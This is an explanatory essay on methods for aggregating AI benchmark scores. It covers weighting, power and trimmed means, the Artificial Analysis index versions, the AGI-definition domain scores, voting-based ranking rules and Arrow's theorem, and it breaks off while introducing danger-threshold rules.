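Effective weights don't always need correcting. If the models a company is considering differ by 40 points on one task and by 2 on another, the first task should influence the purchase more, because it accounts for more of the difference in successful work. The weights do need correcting when the spread comes from the scale, as with a narrow Elo range, or when two tests measure one ability that the designer meant to count once.

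### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

All these choices appear in the Intelligence Index, a weighted mean that VentureBeat reports developers and business buyers watch closely. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5, which gives a quarter of the weight to each of four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The weights in the previous main version, Artificial Analysis' v4.3 from September, were quite different:

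| Test | What it covers | Weight in v4.3 | Weight in v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% | 15% |
| GDPval-AA | Tasks from many occupations | 10% | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business software | 5% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 10% | 5% |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 5% | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | – | 15% |
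| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through a command line | 10% | 10% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 10% | – |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research workflows | – | 15% |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 10% | 10% (revised) |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual recall and avoiding invented answers | 15% | 15% (revised) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 10% | 10% (revised) |

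The new version moved 30% of the weight to two new tests and kept another 35% on tests whose questions had changed. The declared weights at least prevent the largest tests from dominating. If every question or task counted equally, AA-Omniscience, with 3,000 questions, would make up 58% of the index and CritPt less than 1%.

A shared format is a reason to check two tests for double counting by correlating their scores across models, but it doesn't establish that they measure the same thing. Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science both have agents work through a command line, and together they hold a quarter of the weight, in two different categories. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the first with 67% but scores only 34% on the second, where GPT-6 Astra leads with 63%.

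Claude Opus 5.5 leads version 5 with 58 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57. The best model with open weights, meaning anyone can download them, is Kimi K3.1 Pro with 46, although its developer had not yet released the weights. Open models therefore trail the leader by 12 points, compared with 3 under version 4.3.

Most of the 12 points come from four tests that Artificial Analysis had added or revised. In the published scores, Opus 5.5 leads Kimi by 25 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, 31 on the revised Humanity's Last Exam and 16 on the revised CritPt. After weighting, these leads are worth 3.75, 3.1 and 1.6 index points. No open model came within 18 points of Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode, which adds at least 2.7, bringing the total to just over 11. Artificial Analysis doesn't name the models behind the earlier 3-point gap, so new releases may explain part of the change. Even so, the difference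 between the two gaps mostly reflects the change of tests rather than how quickly open models were falling behind.

The gap between the same two models also changed. On 3 September 2026, Artificial Analysis described GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol as performing similarly on the index. A day later, under v4.2, Astra was 4 points ahead. Under v4.3 it led by 6, with 53 points to Sol's 47. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which had just replaced an easier version, accounted for 1.9 points of that lead, because Astra scored 59.1% on it and Sol 39.9%. Artificial Analysis had reported a score of 59 for Sol in July, so changes to the index lowered Sol's score by 12 points in two months.

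An earlier revision changed the order of two leading models. Under version 3, Gemini 3 Pro had 73 points and Claude Opus 4.5 had 70, the website Aigazine reported. In January 2026, version 4 dropped three well-known tests, including MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Opus 4.5 then had 49 points and Gemini 3 Pro had 48, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. Places below first are likely to be even less stable. When Dehghani and colleagues ranked models on four-task subsets of SuperGLUE, they found six different winners but almost 60 different orders for the top three.

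The newer versions aren't necessarily worse, since harder tests separate the leading models better and private ones are more difficult to game. But a one-point lead can be smaller than the effect of routine maintenance. When Artificial Analysis updated the software that grades answers in August 2026, most models' scores moved by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7.

However, a small lead doesn't always depend on the exact weights. Opus 5.5 beats Astra by 4 points on FrontierCode and loses by 4 on Terminal-Bench-Science. To close a one-point gap in their combined scores, we would have to move 12.5 percentage points of weight from the first test to the second, which is nearly all of FrontierCode's share. Models A and B, whose differences are lopsided, change places after a shift of just over 8 percentage points.

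Sebastian Raschka, a researcher who maintains an online gallery of model designs, records the index version and date with each score and warns that differences between scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models (Raschka, 2026). The gallery also lists category scores, which Raschka calculates separately from the official total. Mistral Large 4 has 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability, and an official total of 26.0. A model without a version 5 total appears as "N/A", even if it has a total from the previous version.

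## Limiting how far strengths offset weaknesses

In the earlier table, raising model A's score on task 5 from 10 to 11 adds as much to its plain mean as raising its score on task 1 from 95 to 96. Someone who thinks the first gain matters more needs a different kind of mean. Weights can't express that view, because extra weight on task 5 would apply equally to a model that already scores 95 on it.

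### The power mean

For an exponent p other than zero, the power mean of n scores is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

As p approaches zero, the result approaches the geometric mean, so M(0) is defined as the geometric mean. Lowering the exponent gives low scores more influence:

| Exponent | Name | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | **70.0** | 64.0 | 66.0 |
| 0.5 | – | 63.6 | **64.0** | 63.7 |
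| 0 | Geometric mean | 54.6 | **64.0** | 61.0 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 33.6 | **64.0** | 54.0 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 10 | **62** | 25 |

Large positive exponents move the result towards the maximum instead, which suits tests where a high score is bad news.

As the exponent falls, B's result hardly changes because its five scores are nearly equal, while the results for A and C drop. The ranking goes from A, C, B at an exponent of 0.56 to B, C, A at 0.50. A much milder penalty than the geometric mean's is therefore enough to change which one ranks first.

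The exponent p determines how many points on one task offset the loss of one point on another. One extra point on a task where a model scores sⱼ raises the combined score by about as much as (sᵢ/sⱼ)^(1 − p) extra points on a task where it scores sᵢ. For model A, a point on task 5 counts as much as one point on task 1 under the arithmetic mean, 9.5 under the geometric mean and about 90 under the harmonic mean.

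The same formula can help a buyer choose an exponent. If the buyer would give up two points on a task scored at 80 to gain one point on a task scored at 20, the exponent is 0.5. A buyer who picks the geometric mean because it is familiar accepts giving up four points for one at those scores.

### Trimming, percentiles and caps

Trimmed means and percentiles also limit the influence of extreme scores, but they can hide the failures that a low exponent would penalise. The best-known trimmed mean in AI research is the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommended it for comparing methods of training AI agents, for example on Atari video games. Two methods scored more than 50 times the human level on a James Bond game, which greatly raised their means.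 The median avoids that problem, but a method could score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median.

Agarwal and colleagues pooled the results of every training run on every game, dropped the lowest and highest quarters, and averaged the rest. They wanted an average that would stay fairly stable when researchers could do only a few runs. That is a good reason to trim if an extreme result is an accident of one run, but not if it is a failure that users will also encounter.

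*SUN* (2026) presents a method for training agents to seek out novelty. One version of the method came second by interquartile mean but fifth by median. It had failed badly in some runs on the two hardest mazes, and the interquartile mean discarded those runs.

*Ranking Models Across a Benchmark*, a tutorial for the Python package evaluma, includes an invented model that scores about 0.82 on five datasets and 0.15 on the other three. Among five models, it ranks last by mean, second by a mean that drops the top and bottom quarters of scores, and first by median. Ranking it first is reasonable if the three low-scoring datasets are unrepresentative, but a user who needs the model to work on all eight should reject it.

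Averaging the lowest scores accounts for how low they are, which a percentile does not. The average of the two lowest scores is 62.5 for B, 48.5 for C and 35 for A. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends reporting this kind of figure, such as the results on the worst fifth of subjects, alongside the mean.

Another option is to cap high scores at a target and leave low ones unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues' "optimality gap" is the average amount by which a method's scores fall short of the target, counting any score above it as a shortfall of zero. With a target of 70, the average shortfall is 6 points for B, 9 for C and 14 for A. This rule suits a buyer for whom 70 is good enough, since A's scores of 95 are then no more useful than C's scores in the seventies.

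### A general-intelligence score with a zero in it

The rule for combining scores affects the result most when a model does very well on some tasks and fails completely on others. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the range and level of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. It divides those abilities into ten domains, based on a leading theory of human intelligence, and gives each domain a tenth of the total score.

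GPT-5 received these scores:

| Domain | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 100% |
| Mathematics | 100% |
| General knowledge | 90% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 70% |
| Hearing and speech | 60% |
| Working memory | 50% |
| Vision | 40% |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 40% |
| Speed | 30% |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0% |

The mean is 58%, compared with 27% for GPT-4. (The paper's detailed results put working memory at 40%, which would make GPT-5's total 57%.)

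Newer models have overtaken GPT-5, so these figures are a worked example, not a description of current AI. Researchers still use them. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), published in November, takes its frontier model's scores from Hendrycks and colleagues. Google DeepMind has a similar framework, presented in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) and designed to profile strengths and weaknesses across ten mental faculties.

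Fourati recalculated GPT-5's total from the same ten scores and got 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean. Fourati averaged the power means over all exponents from −1 to 1 to get the stricter overall score of 24%, and compared that score with results on ARC-AGI-2.

The true geometric mean, however, is zero, because one of the ten scores is zero. The same is true of every power mean with a negative exponent. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with 10⁻⁶. On a scale from 0 to 1, the other nine scores multiply to 0.00907. Multiplying by 10⁻⁶ and taking the tenth root gives 0.157, or 16%. Fourati's formula is written for scores from 0 to 100, and on that scale replacing the zero with 10⁻⁶ would have given about 10%.

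The results depend heavily on this floor:

| Score used in place of 0% | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Average over exponents −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no floor) | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| 0.0001% (Fourati) | 16% | 0% | 24% |
| 1% | 39% | 9% | 36% |

Each tenfold cut in the floor, the number Fourati chose to replace a zero score, lowers the geometric mean by about a fifth. The geometric mean of the nine domains other than memory storage is 59%, so the fall from 58% to 16% comes almost entirely from the zero in memory storage and the floor that replaced it.

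With Fourati's floor, raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0% to 1% would raise its geometric mean from 16% to 39%. Raising the score from 1% to 100% would add about as much again, bringing the mean to 62%. The scores are too coarse to show whether GPT-5 belongs at 0% or 1%, because Hendrycks and colleagues grade each domain in whole points out of ten, which makes 10% the lowest score above zero. They conclude only that GPT-5 has no appreciable long-term storage.

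The averaged score is less sensitive to very small floors, since it would still be 22% with no floor. But it depends on the range of exponents. Averaging from 0 to 1 gives about 46%, while averaging from −1 to 0 gives only about 1%, so including the negative exponents roughly halves the result. Fourati chose the range to penalise imbalance without letting one weak domain decide the score, but another range could do the same.

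Fourati argues that even 24% is an upper bound, because Hendrycks and colleagues also used arithmetic means within each domain. With weighted geometric means, GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19% and its hearing and speech score from 60% to about 1%. Using geometric means both within and across domains would reduce the overall score to about 1%. This argument has the same weakness as the 16% figure, because skills on which GPT-5 scored zero carry 30 of the 100 points. Testers are also more likely to find a zero when they divide a domain more finely.

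An exponent between 0 and 1 penalizes uneven scores and needs no floor, so it can be used when some scores are expected to be zero. With an exponent of 0.5, GPT-5 scores 50%. A model with nine perfect domains and one zero would score 81%, compared with 90% under the arithmetic mean.

### The same problem in a published benchmark

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a suite of 23 reasoning tasks, uses the harmonic mean as its main score to penalise models that do well on only some of the tasks. It first adds 1 to every percentage score to handle zeros. With all questions pooled, DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, got 34.9% right, and the best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, got 23.9%. The harmonic mean reversed their order, with Gemini 2.0 Flash at 9.8 and R1 at 6.8, because R1 scored zero on two tasks.

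The order of R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash depends on the added constant. If the designers had added 10 instead of 1, R1 would have led by 27.2 to 25.4. If they had added 0.1, R1's score would have been about 1.

The causes of the low scores are also unclear. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* attributes most scores below chance to models that ran on too long and never gave a usable answer. This fails a user who needs an answer, but it is weak evidence that the model can't do the reasoning. A strict mean gives these scores the most influence, so testers should check them first.

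Fourati cites this benchmark as outside support for the stricter AGI score, noting that GPT-4's result of roughly 6% is close to the model's averaged AGI score of 7% and far below its arithmetic mean of 27%. But the 6% is a harmonic mean, and it belongs to GPT-4o, a later model that answered 22.3% of the pooled questions correctly, which is much closer to 27%. The comparison is therefore mostly between two strict rules for combining scores.

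### Seventeen benchmarks and a change of order

Fourati's second test avoids the floor problem because it contains no zero scores. It uses the published results of four models from 2025 on 17 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and understanding images. Gemini 3 Pro leads at every exponent from −1 to 1, and its averaged score is 67%.

The models behind it do change places. These results are calculated from the 17 scores that Fourati lists:

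| Rule | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 71.9 | **58.2** | 56.5 | 55.2 |
| Mean of the middle nine | 78.2 | **64.1** | 61.3 | 60.5 |
| Median | 77.0 | **69.5** | 68.0 | 59.6 |
| 25th percentile | 70.5 | 34.9 | **36.2** | 32.6 |
| Mean of the lowest four | 36.6 | 12.2 | **14.6** | 9.6 |
| Geometric mean | 67.3 | 39.7 | **42.3** | 36.2 |
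| Harmonic mean | 61.0 | 10.8 | **16.8** | 6.7 |
| Minimum | 23.4 | 1.0 | **1.6** | 0.5 |

Bold marks the model in second place. GPT-5.1 ranks second under the arithmetic mean, the median and the trimmed mean, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks second under every rule that depends more on low scores. Among power means, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaces GPT-5.1 in second place when the exponent falls below about 0.4.

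Under the geometric mean, Sonnet 4.5 overtakes GPT-5.1 only because of ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can navigate a computer screen. GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% on it and Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2%. Without that benchmark, GPT-5.1 would lead by 46.2 to 42.7. The trimmed mean drops the 3.5% as one of GPT-5.1's four lowest scores, so GPT-5.1 stays second. That ranking would badly mislead a buyer who wants an agent to operate desktop software, but a buyer who wants help with mathematics could safely ignore ScreenSpot-Pro.

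The harmonic mean would favour Sonnet 4.5 over GPT-5.1 even without ScreenSpot-Pro, mainly because of a set of very hard contest problems on which Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.6% and GPT-5.1 scored 1.0%. Both models failed almost completely, and it is hard to think of a use for which this difference should decide between them. Gemini 3 Pro's lead is much better supported, because it is large under all eight rules.

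### Real bottlenecks and ways round them

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their average can mislead. They compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts, and warn that a system with a total score of 90% but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) similarly objects to equal weights, asking whether a system that can't retain anything new between sessions should be called generally intelligent.

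For some work, it is clearly right to limit how far strengths offset weaknesses. An assistant that has to learn a company's procedures over several months needs to remember what it learned, and being better at mathematics won't make up for forgetting it.

Fourati makes a broader case for a strict rule, drawing partly on human psychology. People who do well in one mental ability tend to do well in others, but this is weak support, because a correlation across people doesn't mean that a person who lacks one ability can't use another in its place. The finding that limits on working memory can hold back reasoning is more relevant, but it applies to particular pairs of abilities, not all ten domains at once.

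The AGI score already limits how far strengths can offset weaknesses, because no domain can contribute more than ten points. Mathematics far beyond the level of an educated adult can't make up for missing memory. Some weaknesses also lower several scores, so an additional penalty for imbalance may count the same weakness more than once. Hendrycks and colleagues note, for example, that following a film takes hearing, vision and working memory.

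The main argument against strict rules is that people and tools can make up for a model's weaknesses. A model that can't store memories can read its earlier notes, and one that misremembers facts can search for them. Suppose a tool raises the score on task 5 to 60 for any model that would otherwise do worse. The geometric means become 78.2 for A, 72.6 for C and 64.0 for B, which is the same order as the original arithmetic means gave. A person who takes over task 5, or a second model that is good at it, would have the same effect.

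Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such workarounds hide weaknesses, and that feeding a model ever longer notes takes a lot of computation and eventually fails on work that builds up over days or weeks. That is a good reason not to credit the model itself with memory. But a buyer who will use the model with a customer database should test how well the two work together. If the database is sometimes unavailable, the buyer should also test the model without it.

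Very strict rules also fail to register progress. The minimum and the harmonic mean are both zero for GPT-4 and GPT-5, although GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 in seven of the ten domains. Fourati rejects both rules as overall scores for this reason and recommends publishing the arithmetic mean next to the stricter average. A large gap between the two indicates that abilities are uneven, but readers need the full profile of scores to identify the weak one. Hendrycks and colleagues advise testers to publish that profile with the total.

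## Combining rankings instead of scores

The means in the previous sections need scores on a common scale, and the choice of scale can decide the result. Ranking-based rules don't require that choice because they use only the order of the models on each task. The order stays the same if someone doubles every score on a task or corrects the scores for guessing. A ranking-based rule can therefore combine an Elo rating, a success rate and a running time without converting them to a common scale.

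In the invented example from Colombo and colleagues, one task with unusually large scores put the three systems in the order A, B, C. Adding up each system's ranks reverses the order to C, B, A, because the large scores no longer give that task extra influence.

### Four ranking rules

The five tasks in the earlier table rank models A, B and C in three different ways:

- **Tasks 1, 2 and 3:** A, C, B
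- **Task 4:** C, B, A
- **Task 5:** B, C, A

A model's mean win rate is the share of its comparisons with other models that it wins, over all tasks. Here each model has ten comparisons, two on each task. A wins both comparisons on each of the first three tasks and none on the last two, for a total of six. C wins one on each of the first three tasks, two on task 4 and one on task 5, which also makes six. A and C tie at 60%, and B has 30%.

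The Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, gives a model one point for each rival it beats on a task. With m models, first place on a task earns m − 1 points and last place earns none. If every model has a score on all n tasks, then

mean win rate = Borda points / (n × (m − 1)),

so the two rules always give the same ranking.

Pairwise majority compares two models at a time and ranks the one that does better on more tasks higher. A beats both B and C by three tasks to two, and C beats B by four to one, so the ranking is A, C, B. A model that beats every other model is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who analysed majority votes in 1785.

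The Kemeny consensus is the ranking with the fewest total disagreements with the task rankings, where a disagreement is a pair of models that two rankings put in opposite orders. The order A, C, B has no disagreements with the first three tasks, two with task 4 and three with task 5, for a total of five. The order C, A, B has a total of six, and the other four possible orders have totals from seven to ten, so the Kemeny consensus is A, C, B.

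Trying every order is easy with three models, but 20 models have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders. Faster methods exist, but finding the exact consensus can still be impractical on large leaderboards. Colombo and colleagues recommend the Kemeny consensus in principle and use the Borda count to approximate it. The Borda ranking's total disagreement is guaranteed only to be within five times the minimum. In this example, the Borda count ties A and C, while the Kemeny consensus ranks one above the other.

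### A weaker model changes the winner

Suppose a developer releases model D, which scores 50, 50, 50, 61 and 20 on the five tasks. D is worse than C on every task, and no one choosing the best model would pick it. But it breaks the tie between A and C:

| Model | Wins without D | Wins with D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 9 of 15 |
| B | 3 of 10 | 8 of 15 |
| C | 6 of 10 | **11 of 15** |
| D | – | 2 of 15 |

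Adding D gives C five more wins but A only three, because D narrowly beats A on tasks 4 and 5. The original models have not changed, and A still beats C on three of the five tasks.

A different newcomer could put A ahead. If a model scoring 85, 85, 85, 50 and 5 joined instead of D, A would beat it on every task and C would beat it on only two, so A would lead C by 11 wins to 8. A developer could exploit this by submitting weak models that lose to its own best model but sometimes beat a competitor's.

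Pairwise majority doesn't have this problem, because its comparison between A and C doesn't involve D. With D included, it gives the ranking A, C, B, D.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every ranking-based rule has some defect of this kind. With at least three models and two tasks, no rule can meet all four of these conditions:

- The rule turns every possible combination of task rankings into one consistent overall ranking.
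- If every task puts one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- No single task always decides the overall ranking.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how each task orders those two.

The last condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the mean win rate and the Borda count both fail it. Pairwise majority meets it but fails the first condition, because majorities can form a cycle in which one model beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. The Kemeny consensus always produces a ranking, so it must violate independence in some cases, although adding D does not show this here.

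*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) points out that Arrow's theorem applies to popular test suites such as HELM, a collection of language-model tests from Stanford University that has ranked models by mean win rate. The theorem doesn't cover rules that use the sizes of the scores, such as the arithmetic mean. A's mean is 70 whichever other models are in the comparison. But if scores are rescaled in a way that depends on which models are compared, as in min–max scaling, adding a model can still change the order of the others.

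The theorem proves that bad cases exist, but it doesn't show how often they occur with real models, which a test designer also needs to know.

### How often real rankings misbehave

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues looked for both problems in HELM's MMLU results, which cover 23 models and 57 subjects. Within each subject, they combined measures of performance, such as accuracy, response time and answer length, instead of combining tasks. Each measure had one vote.

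Majority cycles occurred in 51 of the 57 subjects. On formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. The last result depends partly on the difference between average answer lengths of 1.00 and 1.17 bytes, which hardly any user would care about.

The figure of 51 shows that cycles are easy to find, but it is a poor estimate of how often a benchmark designer would encounter one. Gordienko and colleagues searched all 20 combinations of three measures from a list of six, and counted a subject if any three models formed a cycle under any combination. In a separate experiment, they applied pairwise majority to many smaller sets of models and combinations of measures, and it produced a consistent ranking in about 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings.

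To test independence, they ranked the 15 most accurate models in each subject by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, the addition changed the order of at least two of the original 15. On high-school world history, adding Llama-2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's. Model D changed the order in the same way.

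Gordienko and colleagues also studied three conditions under which pairwise majority avoids cycles:

- **Single-peaked rankings:** the models can be lined up so that each measure has one favourite, and models become less preferred with distance from it on either side. The guarantee requires an odd number of measures.
- **Group-separable rankings:** any set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that each measure puts one whole group above the other. The measures may disagree about which group is better. This guarantee also requires an odd number of measures.
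- **Nearly identical rankings:** no two measures disagree about the order of more than one pair of models.

The A/B/C table meets the first condition if the models are arranged in the order A, C, B. On task 5, for example, B ranks first, C second and A third. The condition still holds if D is added after B.

The experiment paired each of 83 sets of three to nine models with each of 42 combinations of three to six measures, giving 3,486 settings. In 1,426 of these settings, the rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects. In 1,620 (46%), at least one of the three conditions held on every subject.

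Much of this success came from measures that were almost the same. Four of the six were slightly different ways of deciding whether an answer was correct. The rankings were single-peaked on every subject in 411 of the 415 settings that used only those four, compared with 1,015 of the 3,071 settings that included time or length.

Rankings are also less likely to be single-peaked when more models are compared. With three measures, the rankings on a single subject were single-peaked 93% of the time for sets of three models and 23% of the time for sets of nine. A leaderboard with dozens of models and conflicting measures therefore probably won't have single-peaked rankings. Majority rankings can still be consistent without them, and were consistent in 80% of the cases with nine models and three measures.

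When the majority ranking isn't consistent, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a model that beats all the others. If there is none, they take the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and choose from it according to the user's priorities. They tested this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results, comparing seven methods on accuracy, training time and prediction time. Pairwise majority gave a full ranking on 40 datasets and an overall winner on another 21. On 18 of the remaining 19, it ruled out some methods. This procedure is sensible for a buyer, who needs one good model and not a complete ranking.

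### Diverse tasks make rankings less stable

A suite with varied tasks covers more of what a model can do, but its tasks are more likely to rank models differently. Zhang and Hardt measured how much rankings differed between tasks in eleven suites that combine rankings and seven that average scores. They then measured how far each suite's overall ranking could move after changes they thought should not affect it.

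Zhang and Hardt tested the ranking-based suites by adding weaker models. They ranked the top fifth of the models by mean win rate, then searched for the group of lower-ranked models whose addition would change that order most. In more than half of the suites, at least one model moved by at least half the length of the ranking. Suites with more disagreement between tasks tended to be less stable, with a correlation of 0.61. These results are worst cases, because the search picked the most disruptive models. The eleven suites are also not independent, because seven come from one project that tests image generators and three come from HELM.

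For the suites that average scores, some of a task's correct answers were replaced with random ones. This usually leaves the models in the same order on that task but shrinks the gaps between them, which has the same effect as lowering the task's weight. The correlation between disagreement and instability was 0.96.

Some of these changes were probably not trivial. Zhang and Hardt allowed the random answers to replace 99% or more of a task's answers, which amounts to cutting the task's weight by a factor of at least 100. The result of a milder test is more worrying. When they limited the random answers to half of each task on OpenLLM, a suite of six varied tasks, one of the 100 models still moved by 45% of the length of the ranking, or about 45 places.

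Some link between task diversity and ranking instability is inevitable. If every task ranks A above C, A will have more wins than C no matter which other models are added, and a higher mean under any positive weights. A designer can get a stable ranking by using tasks that all measure the same thing, but the suite would then provide little information about other abilities.

### How often voting rules change the top system

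Rofin and colleagues compared eight voting rules with the usual mean on three benchmarks. The rules included the Borda count, a plurality rule that counts only first places, and the Copeland rule, which subtracts each system's majority defeats from its majority victories. The number of rules that gave a different result for first place varied widely:

| Benchmark | Systems | Rules that disagreed with the mean |
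|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 30 | 2 of 8 |
| SuperGLUE | 22 | 7 of 8 |
| VALUE (video and language) | 7 | 3 of 8 |

Of the seven rules applied to SuperGLUE, one produced a tie, another produced no winner, and three ranked the human baseline first, which the benchmark lists alongside the AI systems. On GLUE, the human baseline rose from 15th place under the mean to second under the plurality rule, because people had the best scores on several tasks. The choice of rule can therefore determine whether AI appears to have overtaken people on these benchmarks.

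The rules also differed in how often adding new systems changed the order of existing ones. Rofin and colleagues started with two randomly chosen GLUE systems and added others one at a time. The order of the original two changed an average of about eight times under the Borda count and about three times under the Copeland rule, but never under the mean.

Colombo and colleagues found less disagreement between the mean and the Borda count when they combined task scores. Both rules chose the same top system on GLUE, SuperGLUE and the multilingual test XTREME. The full rankings were also similar, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.92, although the system ranked third on XTREME by the mean came sixth by the Borda count. They used a larger set of GLUE systems than Rofin and colleagues did.

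The results were very different when they started from scores for individual texts, such as summaries, translations and image descriptions. They compared the mean with two versions of the Borda count. One pooled the rankings for every text and every quality measure, while the other combined the texts within each measure before combining the measures. Each of the three methods picked a different top system on eight of nine datasets. The two Borda versions barely agreed, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.28. Even with rankings, the result therefore depends on which ones are combined and in what order.

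Colombo and colleagues prefer the Borda count partly because it changed less than the mean when they removed tasks. They also ran a simulation in which some of 20 tasks ranked the systems in reverse. As few as two to five reversed tasks could badly distort the mean, depending on how clearly the other tasks separated the systems, while the better Borda version withstood about ten. But the reversed tasks could also have much larger gaps between systems than the ordinary ones, which gave them extra influence on the mean. The simulation is therefore good evidence that rankings protect against a badly scaled task, but weaker evidence that they protect against one that ranks the systems wrongly.

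The choice of rule matters less when all the tests measure one skill. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) applied 72 ranking methods to 20 models on four sets of competition mathematics problems. Each model attempted every problem 80 times. Depending on the problem set, between 19 and 34 methods ranked the models in exactly the same order as average accuracy did, and the mean correlation with that order was at least 0.93. Some voting rules were among the methods that differed most from it.

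Stability alone isn't a good reason to choose a rule. When Hariri and colleagues pooled the four problem sets and used one attempt per problem, a voting rule that repeatedly eliminates low-scoring models came closer than any other method to reproducing its own 80-attempt ranking. But its single-attempt rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with the final accuracy ranking, compared with 0.87 for single-attempt rankings based on plain accuracy.

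### What a ranking leaves out

All these rules discard the size of each lead, which is the main objection to them. Model A loses to B by 3 points on task 4 and by 52 on task 5, and each loss counts as one defeat. In the original three-model comparison, raising A's score on task 5 from 10 to 24 would change nothing, since A would still come last on that task, but raising its score on task 4 from 60 to 64 would earn it another win and put it ahead of C. A developer who wants a high win rate therefore has a reason to work on near-ties and ignore severe weaknesses.

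Real leaderboards have the same problem. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) uses a mean score, and so does the same group's leaderboard for work with long texts. The long-text results cover 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task, so it is easy to calculate what the mean win rate would have been, counting ties as half a win:

| Model | Mean score | Place | Mean win rate | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
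| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 1 | 92% | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 2 | 65% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 3 | 70% | 3 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 4 | 67% | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 5 | 72% | 2 |

GPT-4.1 leads comfortably whether scores or rankings are combined, but GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick change places. Maverick beats GPT-4.1 mini on three of the five tasks. Two of those wins are by 0.1 and 0.7 points out of 100, which could easily be noise, while its two losses are by 4 and 9 points. Maverick's second place in the combined ranking also depends on which other models are compared. Without Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a weaker model, it would tie with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

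Scores on one task, summarising novels, run only from 0.110 to 0.176, so that task has little effect on the mean. The win rate gives it as much influence as the other tasks. This is an improvement if small differences in summary scores reflect real differences in quality, and a mistake otherwise.

For a company that divides its queries equally among the five tasks in the A/B/C table, A is still the best choice because it has the highest mean, even though C has the highest win rate once D is added. Rankings are more useful when the scores have no common unit and nobody can justify a way of converting them to one.

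A ranking alone can't show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Suppose the five tasks are hacking tests with a threshold of 90. Halving every model's scores would leave all the rankings and win rates the same, but model A's highest score would fall from 95 to 47.5, well below the threshold.

Setting the threshold on the win rate itself would be worse. With a limit of 70%, the release of D, a weaker model, would trigger restrictions on C by raising C's win rate from 60% to 73%, although C had become no more dangerous. Strong new models would have the opposite effect, lowering the win rates of existing models that were as capable as before.

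Win rates can't track the progress of the whole field either, because they always average 50% across the models in a comparison, however capable those models are. Comparing each model with a fixed reference, such as human experts' scores, avoids this problem. But the result then depends on how high the reference is, so someone still has to decide what level of performance counts as dangerous.

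## Deciding whether a danger threshold has been crossed

Once people agree on what level of performance is dangerous, they still have to decide which models have reached it. Most threats involve several abilities, and a model may have only some of them. Suppose a harmful project has five steps, the threshold is 50, and three invented models get these scores:

| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Mean |
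|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 85 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Q | 58 | 56 | 54 | 52 | 51 | 54.2 |
| R | 90 | 85 | 80 | 75 | 10 | 68 |

The any-task rule flags all three models, because each has at least one score of 50 or more. A threshold on the mean flags Q and R. The all-tasks rule, which requires every score to reach the threshold, flags only Q.

### AND-gates and OR-gates

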